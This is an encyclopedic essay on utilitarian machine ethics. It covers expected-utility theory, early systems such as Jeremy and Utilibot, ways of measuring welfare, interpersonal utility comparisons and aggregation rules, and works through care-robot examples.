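# Utilitarian machine ethics: guiding autonomous agents with utility functions

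## What a utilitarian agent is

Utilitarian machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine act well by giving it a number to maximise that measures how well life goes for everyone the machine's actions affect. It is part of machine ethics, which studies how to make machines' decisions ethically acceptable. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes this field from the older subject of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. It gives the example of a credit card company's computer that blocked Colin Allen's card at a petrol pump almost 2,000 miles from home, without any employee making the decision. The consequences were minor, but a similar system could one day refuse a patient an operation.

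Designers of ethical machines usually draw on one of three families of ethical theory. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, deontology by whether it respects certain rules or duties, and virtue ethics by the character it displays. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. A consequentialist approves because sparing the man pain and humiliation outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she showed courage and benevolence. The theories agree in this case, but they disagree when keeping a promise or respecting a right leaves people worse off overall.

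Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory and has two versions. Under act utilitarianism, the right act is the available act that produces the most total welfare. Under rule utilitarianism, right acts follow the rules whose general adoption would produce the most welfare, so an act can be right even if an alternative would have produced more welfare in that case. A rule-utilitarian robot could behave just like a duty-based one, since both would check their options against a list of rules, but the reasons for including those rules would differ.

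### Two meanings of "utility"

The classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that decision theorists today usually define utility by preference, so A has more utility than B for an agent if the agent prefers A to B. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent should prefer, and the preferences can be about anything.

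The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when such numbers exist. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning prospects in which each outcome has a known probability, and they asked four things of its preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
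- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so good or so terrible that long enough odds could not offset it.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

They proved that an agent whose preferences pass all four tests chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. To build the function by hand, one assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with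 probability q and the worst otherwise.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so anyone may add a constant to all the numbers, or multiply them all by the same positive factor, without changing any decision. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers, however, can change a decision. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If carrying it is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, which keeps them in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

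An agent can satisfy the axioms without being benevolent, because they restrict the pattern of its preferences but not their content. A robot that wanted to cause as much pain as possible would have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function if it ranked its options consistently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the numerical scale had any normative significance, as Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility*. So anyone who argues that rational agents maximise utility, and that a rational machine would therefore be a utilitarian, confuses two meanings of "utility". The economist John Harsanyi later connected the two more carefully, using extra assumptions about how society's preferences relate to individuals'. The benevolence has to come from the designer, who decides that the function will measure welfare, meaning how well a being's life goes for that being.

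Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. An engineer can build a maximiser even if rationality doesn't require one, but a robot with only a vague idea of the odds lacks the exact probabilities that the calculation needs.

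### The decision rule and the loop around it

A utilitarian agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the total welfare in that outcome. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes the usual approach, which is to define U with a welfare function for everyone the decision might affect and then maximise the expected total.

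The computer scientist James Gips had given a more general formula in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper for a 1991 workshop. The score of a situation is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good that person i receives and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, so the same program can be either one depending on its weights.

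The formula does not quite match the definition of act utilitarianism, which refers to the welfare an act actually produces, not the welfare one could expect from it. Critics have treated this mismatch as fatal because no robot can know what will actually happen. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), a design for a home robot that chooses by expected utility, replies that most utilitarians use the principle of utility as a criterion of right action, not as a procedure for making decisions. The robot can keep that criterion and use expected utility as its procedure. I find no flaw in this reply, though it has a drawback.

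 A robot can follow its procedure faultlessly and still do the wrong thing, whenever the improbable happens.

To apply the rule, Gips's robot would need to describe its situation, generate possible actions, predict where each would lead, and evaluate the results. A working machine then chooses an action, carries it out, and observes its situation again to repeat the process. Gips placed the ethical part in the evaluation alone. That seems too simple, because even a humane scoring method can't account for actions the robot never generates or harms it fails to predict.

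When one choice affects later ones, engineers often model the problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, transition probabilities (the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state) and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever still matters from the past. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected sum of rewards. Designers commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the sum becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

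A learning agent receives a number called a reward at each step, and training pushes it to accumulate as much reward as it can. The reward can stand for points in a game or parcels delivered. The agent is utilitarian only if its rewards track the welfare of everyone it affects. The discount factor is also a moral choice, because it makes a person's pain next year count for less than the same pain today, and many utilitarians reject that difference in weight.

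### Ann, Ben and the fall alarm

Suppose a care robot is helping Ann with her lunch when a fall alarm goes off in Ben's room. The robot can finish helping Ann or go and check on Ben. Checking lowers Ann's welfare by 4 units, because she has to wait and her food gets cold. If Ben has fallen, prompt help raises his welfare by 50 units. If the alarm is false, his welfare doesn't change. The table gives the change in total welfare, compared with finishing Ann's lunch.

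| Action | Ben has fallen (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish helping Ann | 0 | 0 |
| Check on Ben | 50 − 4 = 46 | −4 |

The expected gain from checking is 46p − 4(1 − p), or 50p − 4, so the robot should check when p, the chance of a real fall, is above 0.08. If one alarm in twenty is real, checking loses 1.5 units on average and the robot stays with Ann, but if one in five is real, checking gains 6 units on average and the robot goes to check.

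Some readers will object to a robot that carries on with lunch when there is a 7% chance that a man is lying on the floor. A utilitarian can answer that their discomfort shows 50 is too low a figure for a fall. Raising it to 400 lowers the threshold to 0.01. That answer may well be right, but if the designer keeps adjusting the figures until the robot does what already seemed right, the designer's prior judgment is determining the robot's behavior rather than the calculation.

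The example also assumes that a unit of welfare for Ann is the same size as a unit for Ben. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not justify this assumption, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten would represent his preferences equally well. The expected gain would then be 500p − 4 and the threshold 0.008, though nothing about Ben would have changed. Philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons.

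Allen and colleagues raised a similar case when they asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should control that setting. Suppose Ann owns the robot and can set Ben's weight, which a strict utilitarian would not allow. If she sets it to one half, the threshold doubles to 0.16. If she sets it to zero, the robot never goes.

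### From moral arithmetic to working programs

Bentham proposed in the late 18th century that the moral act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting each person equally. An article in Scientific American cites the "moral arithmetic" of Bentham and Mill in reply to people who think machines cannot compute ethics. In 1982 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would infer consistent ethical systems from existing writings and work out their consequences. The first utilitarian programs followed in the 2000s, among them Jeremy, an ethical adviser named after Bentham, and the design for Utilibot.

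In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues looked for such systems that someone had built, or had described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers describing 48 of them. They classed nine systems as purely consequentialist and fifteen as purely deontological. Twelve more combined theories, and none relied on virtue ethics alone. Nearly all the consequentialist systems used act utilitarianism, so the survey did not separate the act and rule versions.

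In seven of the hybrids, one kind of theory ranked above the other, and in six of those the builders ranked duties above consequences rather than trust maximisation with the final decision. These counts stop at 2020, and they measure activity more than success, because some authors only described their system or ran it through a few example scenarios.

The survey left out simulations of how ethics emerges among artificial agents. This matters because "agent-based" can describe either the design of a single agent, such as the robot in Ann's room, or a computer model of many agents, each following its own decision rule, which researchers run to see what happens to the group. Whether one robot should answer Ben's alarm is a design question, but researchers would use a simulation to study whether residents would start pressing their alarms for company once every care home had such a robot.

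### What supporters claim for it

Supporters say that a utilitarian machine would be impartial because it would give everyone equal weight, whereas people favour themselves and those close to them. The formula does weigh everyone equally, but a robot can only apply it to the people it has information about. For practical reasons, Cloos wanted the first Utilibot to monitor a single user.

They also say that the approach makes trade-offs explicit. Anyone who dislikes what the care robot does can point to the 4 or the 50 and argue for a different figure. But the figures are hard to obtain. Gips granted that consequentialism might look like the most "scientific" theory and the easiest to put into a robot, but he saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in predicting people's happiness in a form that one can add up or even compare. He thought duty-based theories were more promising.

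A related claim is that people can inspect the machine's reasons. Fisher and colleagues note that when engineers write out moral reasoning explicitly, they can in principle use formal verification to check mathematically that it works as intended, whereas a system that learned its morality from data may be unable to explain its choices. But a robot with explicit duties also has this advantage, and a utilitarian robot loses it if its utility function comes from training.

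The last claim is that utilitarianism suits the way engineers build agents, which already predict and optimise. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot builder welcomes a machine's ability to estimate consequences, in that case with an internal simulation called a consequence engine. The piece also quotes a more cautious view, that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so a robot that estimates them can take account of one kind of moral consideration even if it cannot pick the right action all things considered. This view is much easier to defend, but it would be equally true of a robot that put duties first.

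## Measuring how well off people are

The 4 units for Ann's cold lunch and the 50 for Ben's fall are made up. Anyone building the care robot would have to replace them with measurements, and would first have to decide what to measure. Some views equate a person's welfare with pleasure, others with getting what the person wants, and others with things that are good for people whatever they feel or want, such as health. Designers of utilitarian machines have tried all three. No sensor measures welfare directly, so a working machine needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare.

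### Pleasure

Jeremy, the ethical adviser named after Bentham, measured how well off people are by their pleasure. Its builders, an ethicist and two computer scientists, started around 2004 with hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and displeasure count. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain that this was the one theory clearly intended to make ethics computable. The full calculation uses three numbers for each person and each action: how intense the pleasure would be (from 2 for very pleasurable to −2 for very displeasurable), how long it would last, and how probable it is. One multiplies the three, adds the products for everyone affected, and picks the action with the highest total.

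Suppose the care robot is choosing music for the lounge, where Ann will sit for three hours and Ben for two. Opera would delight Ann and might annoy Ben. Both would probably enjoy dance records a little.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opera | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 3.8 |
| 2. Dance records | 1 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 4.0 |

The records win narrowly.

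The program itself was simpler than this, with no field for duration. Its users described an action, named a person it would affect, and chose the strength of that person's pleasure or displeasure from five options and its likelihood from three, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Leaving out duration doesn't change the result in the lounge, where the records still score higher than the opera, 1.6 to 1.1. But if Ann stayed for four hours, the full formula would favour the opera, 5.4 to 4.8, while Jeremy would still recommend the records. According to a guide from Lander University, Bentham's own list also included propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether it leads to more of the same) and purity (whether it is free of a painful aftermath). Programmers have since coded Bentham's variables for simulated agents.

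The five-point scale causes more trouble than the missing field. Suppose a practical joke would mildly amuse three residents and terrify a fourth, each with likelihood 0.8. The three residents' amusement adds 2.4 to the total, but the fourth's terror subtracts only 1.6 because nothing can score below −2. The program therefore recommends the joke over doing nothing. A wider scale would fix this case, but someone would have to decide how wide to make it.

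The user supplied all the numbers. The builders saw this as a reason to start with an adviser, since getting the data is a hard problem for AI in general and a program can prompt a person for it. They concluded that, given the same data, a machine could follow the theory at least as well as people do, and perhaps better. But those data can be biased. If Ann fills in the form, she can enter Ben's annoyance as "not very likely", and the program will use her biased estimates in an otherwise impartial calculation. The team later gave up on the theory for a different reason, its treatment of individual rights, but kept a scale from −2 to 2 for scoring how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

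Even honest answers would be an imperfect measure, because people get used to their circumstances. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that happiness and satisfaction with life depend on adaptation, aspirations, and whom people compare themselves with. A slave who has come to accept slavery may feel happier than a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. Jeremy would record that freeing the slave brings little pleasure and that indulging the millionaire brings a lot.

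### Health and safety

Cloos wanted numbers that a robot could collect for itself. The first version of Utilibot would measure well-being by how well the body is working, using a wearable NASA monitor that transmits heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Its software would have four parts:

- The user network estimates the person's state of health. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, which stores the probabilities that link causes to effects (high blood pressure to stroke, for example) and updates its estimate from moment to moment as readings arrive.
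- The environment network does the same for the home. It links wet floors to falls and carbon monoxide to poisoning, and keeps a map of the hazards.
- The decision network joins these two, adds the actions open to the robot, and gives each possible outcome a utility.
- The planner turns the result into a Markov decision process and solves it for the best policy.

For instance, someone could fall on a freshly mopped kitchen floor before it dries. The robot would check its user's habits and calendar, perhaps ask whether the user plans to go into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes, and mop when a fall is least likely.

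Nobody built this robot, but Cloos pointed to existing components for moving, seeing and planning, and proposed tests. Tolmeijer and colleagues call the description "a realistic thought experiment" and list no evaluation. Cloos deferred accounting for pleasure and pain to Utilibot 2.0, and for a second person to Utilibot 3.0.

The utilities run from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs. Cloos argues that this scale avoids arbitrariness because biology fixes the ideal values, such as a blood pressure of 120/80. But biology doesn't fix the distances between better and worse states. Cloos suggests −1,000 for a fatal temperature of 108°F and perhaps −800 for a high fever of 104°F. A gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect vital signs has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 1,000 = −800. A robot with these numbers would therefore be indifferent between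 leaving its user with the fever and giving a treatment that kills nine patients in ten. The −800 was only an illustration, and a builder would surely have changed it, but it looks quite reasonable before one does this calculation.

Unlike reported pleasure, vital signs don't improve just because someone has lowered their expectations. But they leave out most of what people care about. A lonely man with an excellent heart scores close to +1,000, and the robot can't raise that score by letting him drink wine or climb a ladder. These omissions matter more the harder a machine optimises a proxy like this.

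### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists can avoid mistakes like the one about the fever by asking people which gambles they would accept. Their quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. A year in any other state of health gets a weight, usually between 0 and 1 but sometimes below 0. One method, the standard gamble, gets the weights from von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst. If someone would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be rid of chronic back pain, a year with that pain gets a weight of 0.9.

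A treatment's score is the number of years it adds multiplied by their weight. If it would give Ann ten more years at a weight of 0.5, it scores 5 QALYs, and if it would give Ben four more years in full health, it scores 4. A robot that goes by these scores and has only one dose would give it to Ann.

This measure suits a machine better than anything Jeremy or Utilibot used, because its weights come from surveys of many people rather than from one user with a stake in the result, and it puts length and quality of life on a single scale. But adaptation is still a problem when choosing whom to survey, because people who live with a condition often rate it less badly than people who only imagine it. The patients may know something the public doesn't, or they may have stopped hoping for more, and the ratings look the same either way. The arithmetic also implies that if Ann's 0.5 reflects a disability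 the treatment won't cure, saving ten years of her life counts for no more than saving five years of a healthy person's, which many people find hard to accept.

QALYs also measure only health, so they don't count Ann's cold lunch. A designer could add measures of other things, such as friendship, freedom and money, but would then have to weight them against each other. According to Pivato, the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that this only replaces one hard problem with another. It is hard to justify using the same index for two people with very different goals in life.

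### Satisfied preferences

An obvious way to respect such differences is to let each person's own preferences set the weights. Preference utilitarianism does this by defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues that it suits machines better than hedonism does, because it seems impossible to define pleasure for arbitrary agents without referring to their preferences. He also thinks it answers a common kind of objection, that a machine following some principle to the letter would do something nobody wants, since a machine that satisfies preferences would avoid such actions.

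Formal versions of utilitarianism usually start with a list of people and a utility function for each. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with only a physical description of the world and tries to identify which parts of that world have preferences and what those preferences are.

His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that determines the collection's next state from its current one. A history is the full sequence of the collection's states. The rule is not defined in terms of people. A structure is any pattern on any finite group of cells at one moment. If our world were built this way, Ann, a thermostat, a pebble and the left half of a chair would all be structures, and therefore candidates for having preferences.

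To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to achieve a goal, and asks which goal would best explain the choice. A goal is a utility function u that gives every possible history a number. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that structure s has goal u:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

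P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would have picked s. It is high if s is good at bringing u about and few other structures are. Almost anything increases entropy, for example, so increasing entropy is poor evidence that doing so is a structure's goal. P(u) is the goal's plausibility before one looks at the structure. It is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe, which penalises goals contrived to fit whatever the structure does. P(s) is the structure's overall probability across all goals.

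Suppose, using invented numbers, that the only possible goals are keeping the room at 20 degrees, with a prior probability of 0.1, and indifference to everything, with 0.9. Someone who wanted the room at 20 degrees would pick a certain thermostat with probability 0.01, and someone indifferent would pick it with probability 0.0001. The probability that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00009), or about 0.92. Both people are equally likely to pick a pebble, so the probability that the pebble has this goal stays at 0.1.

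A structure's welfare is the sum of all possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability, and the total adds up every structure at every time t:

W(h) = Σₜ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The best history h is the one with the highest W. The formula does not require a list of which things are alive or conscious. Oesterheld assumes that nearly all of a pebble's probability falls on indifference, which has no effect on decisions. He accepts that moral standing comes in degrees, with humans above mice and mice above bacteria.

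No computer could evaluate W. The sums run over all moments, structures and possible utility functions, and Ray Solomonoff's standard measure of a goal's simplicity is itself incomputable. The total may be infinite or depend on the order of the terms, though Oesterheld suggests that one can often still compare two histories term by term. Calculating P(s | u) requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have. Applying the formula to the real world would also require translating it into actual physics and knowing the state of every particle.

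Oesterheld admits that this makes it hard to check whether the formula is a good one, since trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. There is some reason to worry about that, because Ann without one of her hairs is also a structure with almost the same preferences as Ann, and so is Ann without a different hair. The sum therefore seems to count her an astronomical number of times, and to count large people more often than small ones.

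The method also assumes that a structure is good at getting what it wants, and people often aren't. If Ann keeps taking pills that make her ill because she misread the label, her behaviour looks like evidence that she wants to be ill. Preference utilitarians commonly reply that only some preferences should count. According to Pivato, these could be the preferences a person would have if perfectly informed and rational, or "laundered" preferences, which leave out sadistic desires and overrule those of happy slaves. These corrections seem sensible, but the theory was attractive because it deferred to Ann, and each correction gives the designer more say over what is good for her.

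### Comparing Ann's units with Ben's

Even if we knew everyone's preferences perfectly, we still could not tell how large a unit of Ben's utility is compared with a unit of Ann's. This is the problem that came up in the fall alarm example. Oesterheld acknowledges it and sets it aside.

In the lounge, the size of Ben's unit decides the outcome. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by k gives the opera a score of 4.8 − k and the records a score of 2.4 + 1.6k. The records score higher at k = 1, but the opera scores higher once k falls below about 0.92, so reducing Ben's numbers by 8% reverses the choice.

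A utilitarian only needs to compare how much people would gain from a choice. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The answer doesn't depend on which friend is happier to begin with. Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers would therefore not affect the choice, because it raises his numbers for the opera and the records equally.

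Many economists have thought that even comparisons of gains are meaningless, since nobody can look into another person's mind. Lionel Robbins made this case influentially in 1932. Harsanyi replies that people's tastes differ because of factors such as genes, education and experience. If R stands for all such factors and A for the person's situation, psychological laws determine the person's utility V(A, R), where V is the same function for everyone. We know little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures, but a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. Harsanyi allows that some cases may be impossible to judge. For example, if people say they greatly enjoy a form of abstract art that doesn't move him, he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

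The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects this reply in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Psychology could explain why Ann came to prefer opera, but it could not measure how well her preferences are satisfied on a scale she shares with Ben. This is a strong objection if welfare is nothing but the satisfaction of preferences, because then there is no further quantity for V to measure. It is weaker if welfare is pleasure, because pleasure is a state of a person that science might one day measure.

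### Working without an exact comparison

One response is to use a rule to put everyone's utilities on the same scale. The simplest rule assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that adding up utilities rescaled this way is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences.

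Much depends on which outcomes the rule covers. If it covers only the two options in the lounge, Ann gives the opera 1 and the records 0, Ben does the reverse, and the result is a tie. The same thing happens whenever two people disagree about two options, even if one has far more at stake than the other. With three people, the rule can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks tea above a walk above music, Ben ranks a walk above music above tea, and Cara ranks music above tea above a walk. If the robot offers two options at a time, tea beats a walk by two to one, a walk beats music, and music beats tea. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every statistical method that rescales within each decision separately has this defect. They recommend rescaling across all the choices one might face, and equalising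 the variance of the utilities (a measure of their spread) instead of the range.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules, such as giving the worst outcome 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1, treat people just as symmetrically as these two. Hausman answers that preference utilitarians have no choice of rule. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other, and the same reasoning applies at the top. He then argues against preference utilitarians on the grounds that the rule has strange results. People who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, since their lives fall further short of the best they can conceive. A commenter on an online summary of Hausman's paper adds that a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best would count for as much as a human's, if bacteria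 have preferences at all. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons could undermine other plausible accounts of welfare too.

Hedonists can instead look for a natural unit of happiness. The essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, a unit that the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed. This unit has some psychological meaning, unlike an arbitrary 0 and 1, but it would give extra weight to people who notice finer differences in their own happiness.

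A more modest response is that many decisions don't need an exact comparison. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which we can answer without an exact way to compare their welfare. He proposed allowing a range of weights for each person and ranking one option above another only if it is better under all the allowed weights. Pivato argues that rough comparisons can settle many policy questions, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. He adds that people already make such comparisons whenever they decide to undergo therapy or get an education, because they are choosing between future selves with different minds.

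The care robot could work this way. Suppose everyone agrees that Ben's unit is worth k times as much as Ann's, where k is between 0.5 and 2. If one alarm in five is real, the expected gain from checking on Ben is 10k − 4, which is positive for every k in that range, so the robot should go. If one alarm in twenty is real, the gain is 2.5k − 4, which is positive for some values of k in the range and negative for others. The choice of music also depends on k. In such cases the robot needs another way to decide, such as asking a member of staff. This seems the best of the replies, because it gives definite answers mostly when one person has much more at stake than the other and leaves other cases undecided, though people could still disagree about the range.

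Engineers can also narrow the machine's job. Tolmeijer and colleagues favour systems for specific domains, and a robot that only dispenses medicine could use QALYs. A year of full health would count the same for Ann and Ben by convention, and many people would accept that as fair without believing that it reveals anything about their minds. A car that scores only physical harm relies on a similar convention. However, a machine with a narrow job ignores everything outside its domain. Utilibot 1.0 monitors only one person, so it never has to compare Ann with Ben, but if it monitors Ann, it stays at her table when Ben falls.

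## Combining the welfare of different people

Suppose the care robot can measure everyone's welfare on one scale and has to plan its afternoons. It can take Ann and Ben on outings while Cara, who can't leave her bed, stays behind, which would put Ann and Ben at 90 and Cara at 10. Or it can stay in and divide its time among them, which would put all three at 60. To choose, it needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines several people's welfare into one score. In the table, wᵢ is the welfare of person i and n is the number of people.

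| Rule | Formula | Outings (90, 90, 10) | Staying in (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | 190 | 180 |
| Average | (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n | 63.3 | 60 |
| Minimum (maximin) | the smallest wᵢ | 10 | 60 |
| Priority-weighted sum | f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ), here with f(w) = √w | 22.1 | 23.2 |

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's welfare. Averaging gives the same ranking if the number of people is the same for every option. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. A priority-weighted sum applies a function f to each person's welfare before adding. Because f rises more and more slowly, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. If f is the square root, raising Cara from 10 to 11 adds about three times as much to the score as raising Ann from 90 to 91.

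Maximin is a more extreme way of favouring Cara than the square-root rule. If the outings would give Ann and Ben 1,000 units each and Cara 59, the robot would go out under the square-root rule, which scores going out at 70.9 and staying home at 23.2. Under maximin, it would still stay home, because going out would leave Cara one unit worse off.

The rules also require different kinds of welfare measurement. The sum requires only the sizes of people's gains and losses. Maximin doesn't require those sizes, but we must be able to tell who is worst off. The square-root rule requires both the sizes and a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to all six numbers in the example, the sum still favours the outings by 10, but the square-root rule now favours them too, by 38.06 to 37.95. So a prioritarian (someone who accepts a priority-weighted sum) has to say what level of welfare counts as zero, as well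 as find a common unit for Ann and Ben.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Why add at all? As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out, Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took this part of it for granted. Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955, his aggregation theorem. It has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states in terms of what is better or worse for people:

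- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

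The overall ranking therefore orders options by the expected value of a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

A coin toss shows why overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose outcome X gives Ann a utility of 100 and Ben 0, Y does the reverse, and Z gives them 50 each. A toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 50, so it is exactly as good as Z for both of them and, by the Pareto principle, exactly as good overall. The overall ranking also obeys expected utility, so the value of the toss is halfway between the values of X and Y, and the value of Z must be too. The same reasoning works for any outcomes and any odds, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which affects no decision) meets this requirement in every case.

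The square-root rule violates the Pareto principle for gambles. With these numbers, X and Y each score 10, while an outcome that gives 49 to both Ann and Ben scores 14. The robot would therefore choose the 49s over the toss, although the toss gives both of them better prospects. Prioritarians can accept this and reject the principle, arguing that the robot knows one of the two will end up with 0. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise instead. If the robot has one theatre ticket, and it would be equally good for Ann or Ben to have it, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing the ticket to Ann. Most people think the toss is fairer. A utilitarian can treat losing a fair toss and being passed over as different outcomes, but this helps only if the difference affects how well Ben's life goes.

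The three premises don't imply equal weights, since a robot that counted Ann a thousand times as heavily as Ben could satisfy all of them. Greaves grants this criticism. Equal weights also require an axiom of impartiality and a shared unit. Harsanyi argued separately for impartiality by imagining an observer who chooses for the group with an equal chance of being any member of it. This observer would expect 63.3 from the outings and 60 from staying in. Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose by maximin. But they would have to be extraordinarily cautious to give up a two-in-three chance of 1,000 because the remaining third offers 59 instead of 60.

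### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent which gambles are better for a person. They could rank outcomes in the same order as welfare does but space them differently. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. A certain welfare of 25 is then as good for Ann as an even chance of 0 or 100. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but adding up utilities now means adding up square roots of welfare. The theorem would then have proved the prioritarian's formula, which implies that the robot should stay in with Cara. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further.

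Greaves replies that the objection assumes differences in welfare already have exact relative sizes. Before decision theory, she argues, words like "happiness" and "well-being" were too vague to settle those sizes, so Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise and then ask whether utilitarianism came out true. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply seems right for how well a life goes as a whole, since it is hard to say what would make one improvement exactly twice as large as another. It is less convincing when a designer measures something that already has its own scale, as Jeremy's builders did with intensity of pleasure. Harsanyi's theorem gives some reason to add up the health weights behind QALYs, if they come from the standard gamble, but no reason to add up Jeremy's scores.

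The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, which *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes as "objective or universally agreed". Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, Ben is 90% sure that it won't, and they ask the robot to run a bet in which the winner gains 10 units of welfare and the loser loses 20. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units, so by the Pareto principle the robot should run it. But their total welfare will fall by 10 units whether or not it rains. More generally, the economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when people differ enough in both beliefs and values, no overall ranking can obey the expected-utility axioms and respect unanimous preferences unless it copies one person's ranking.

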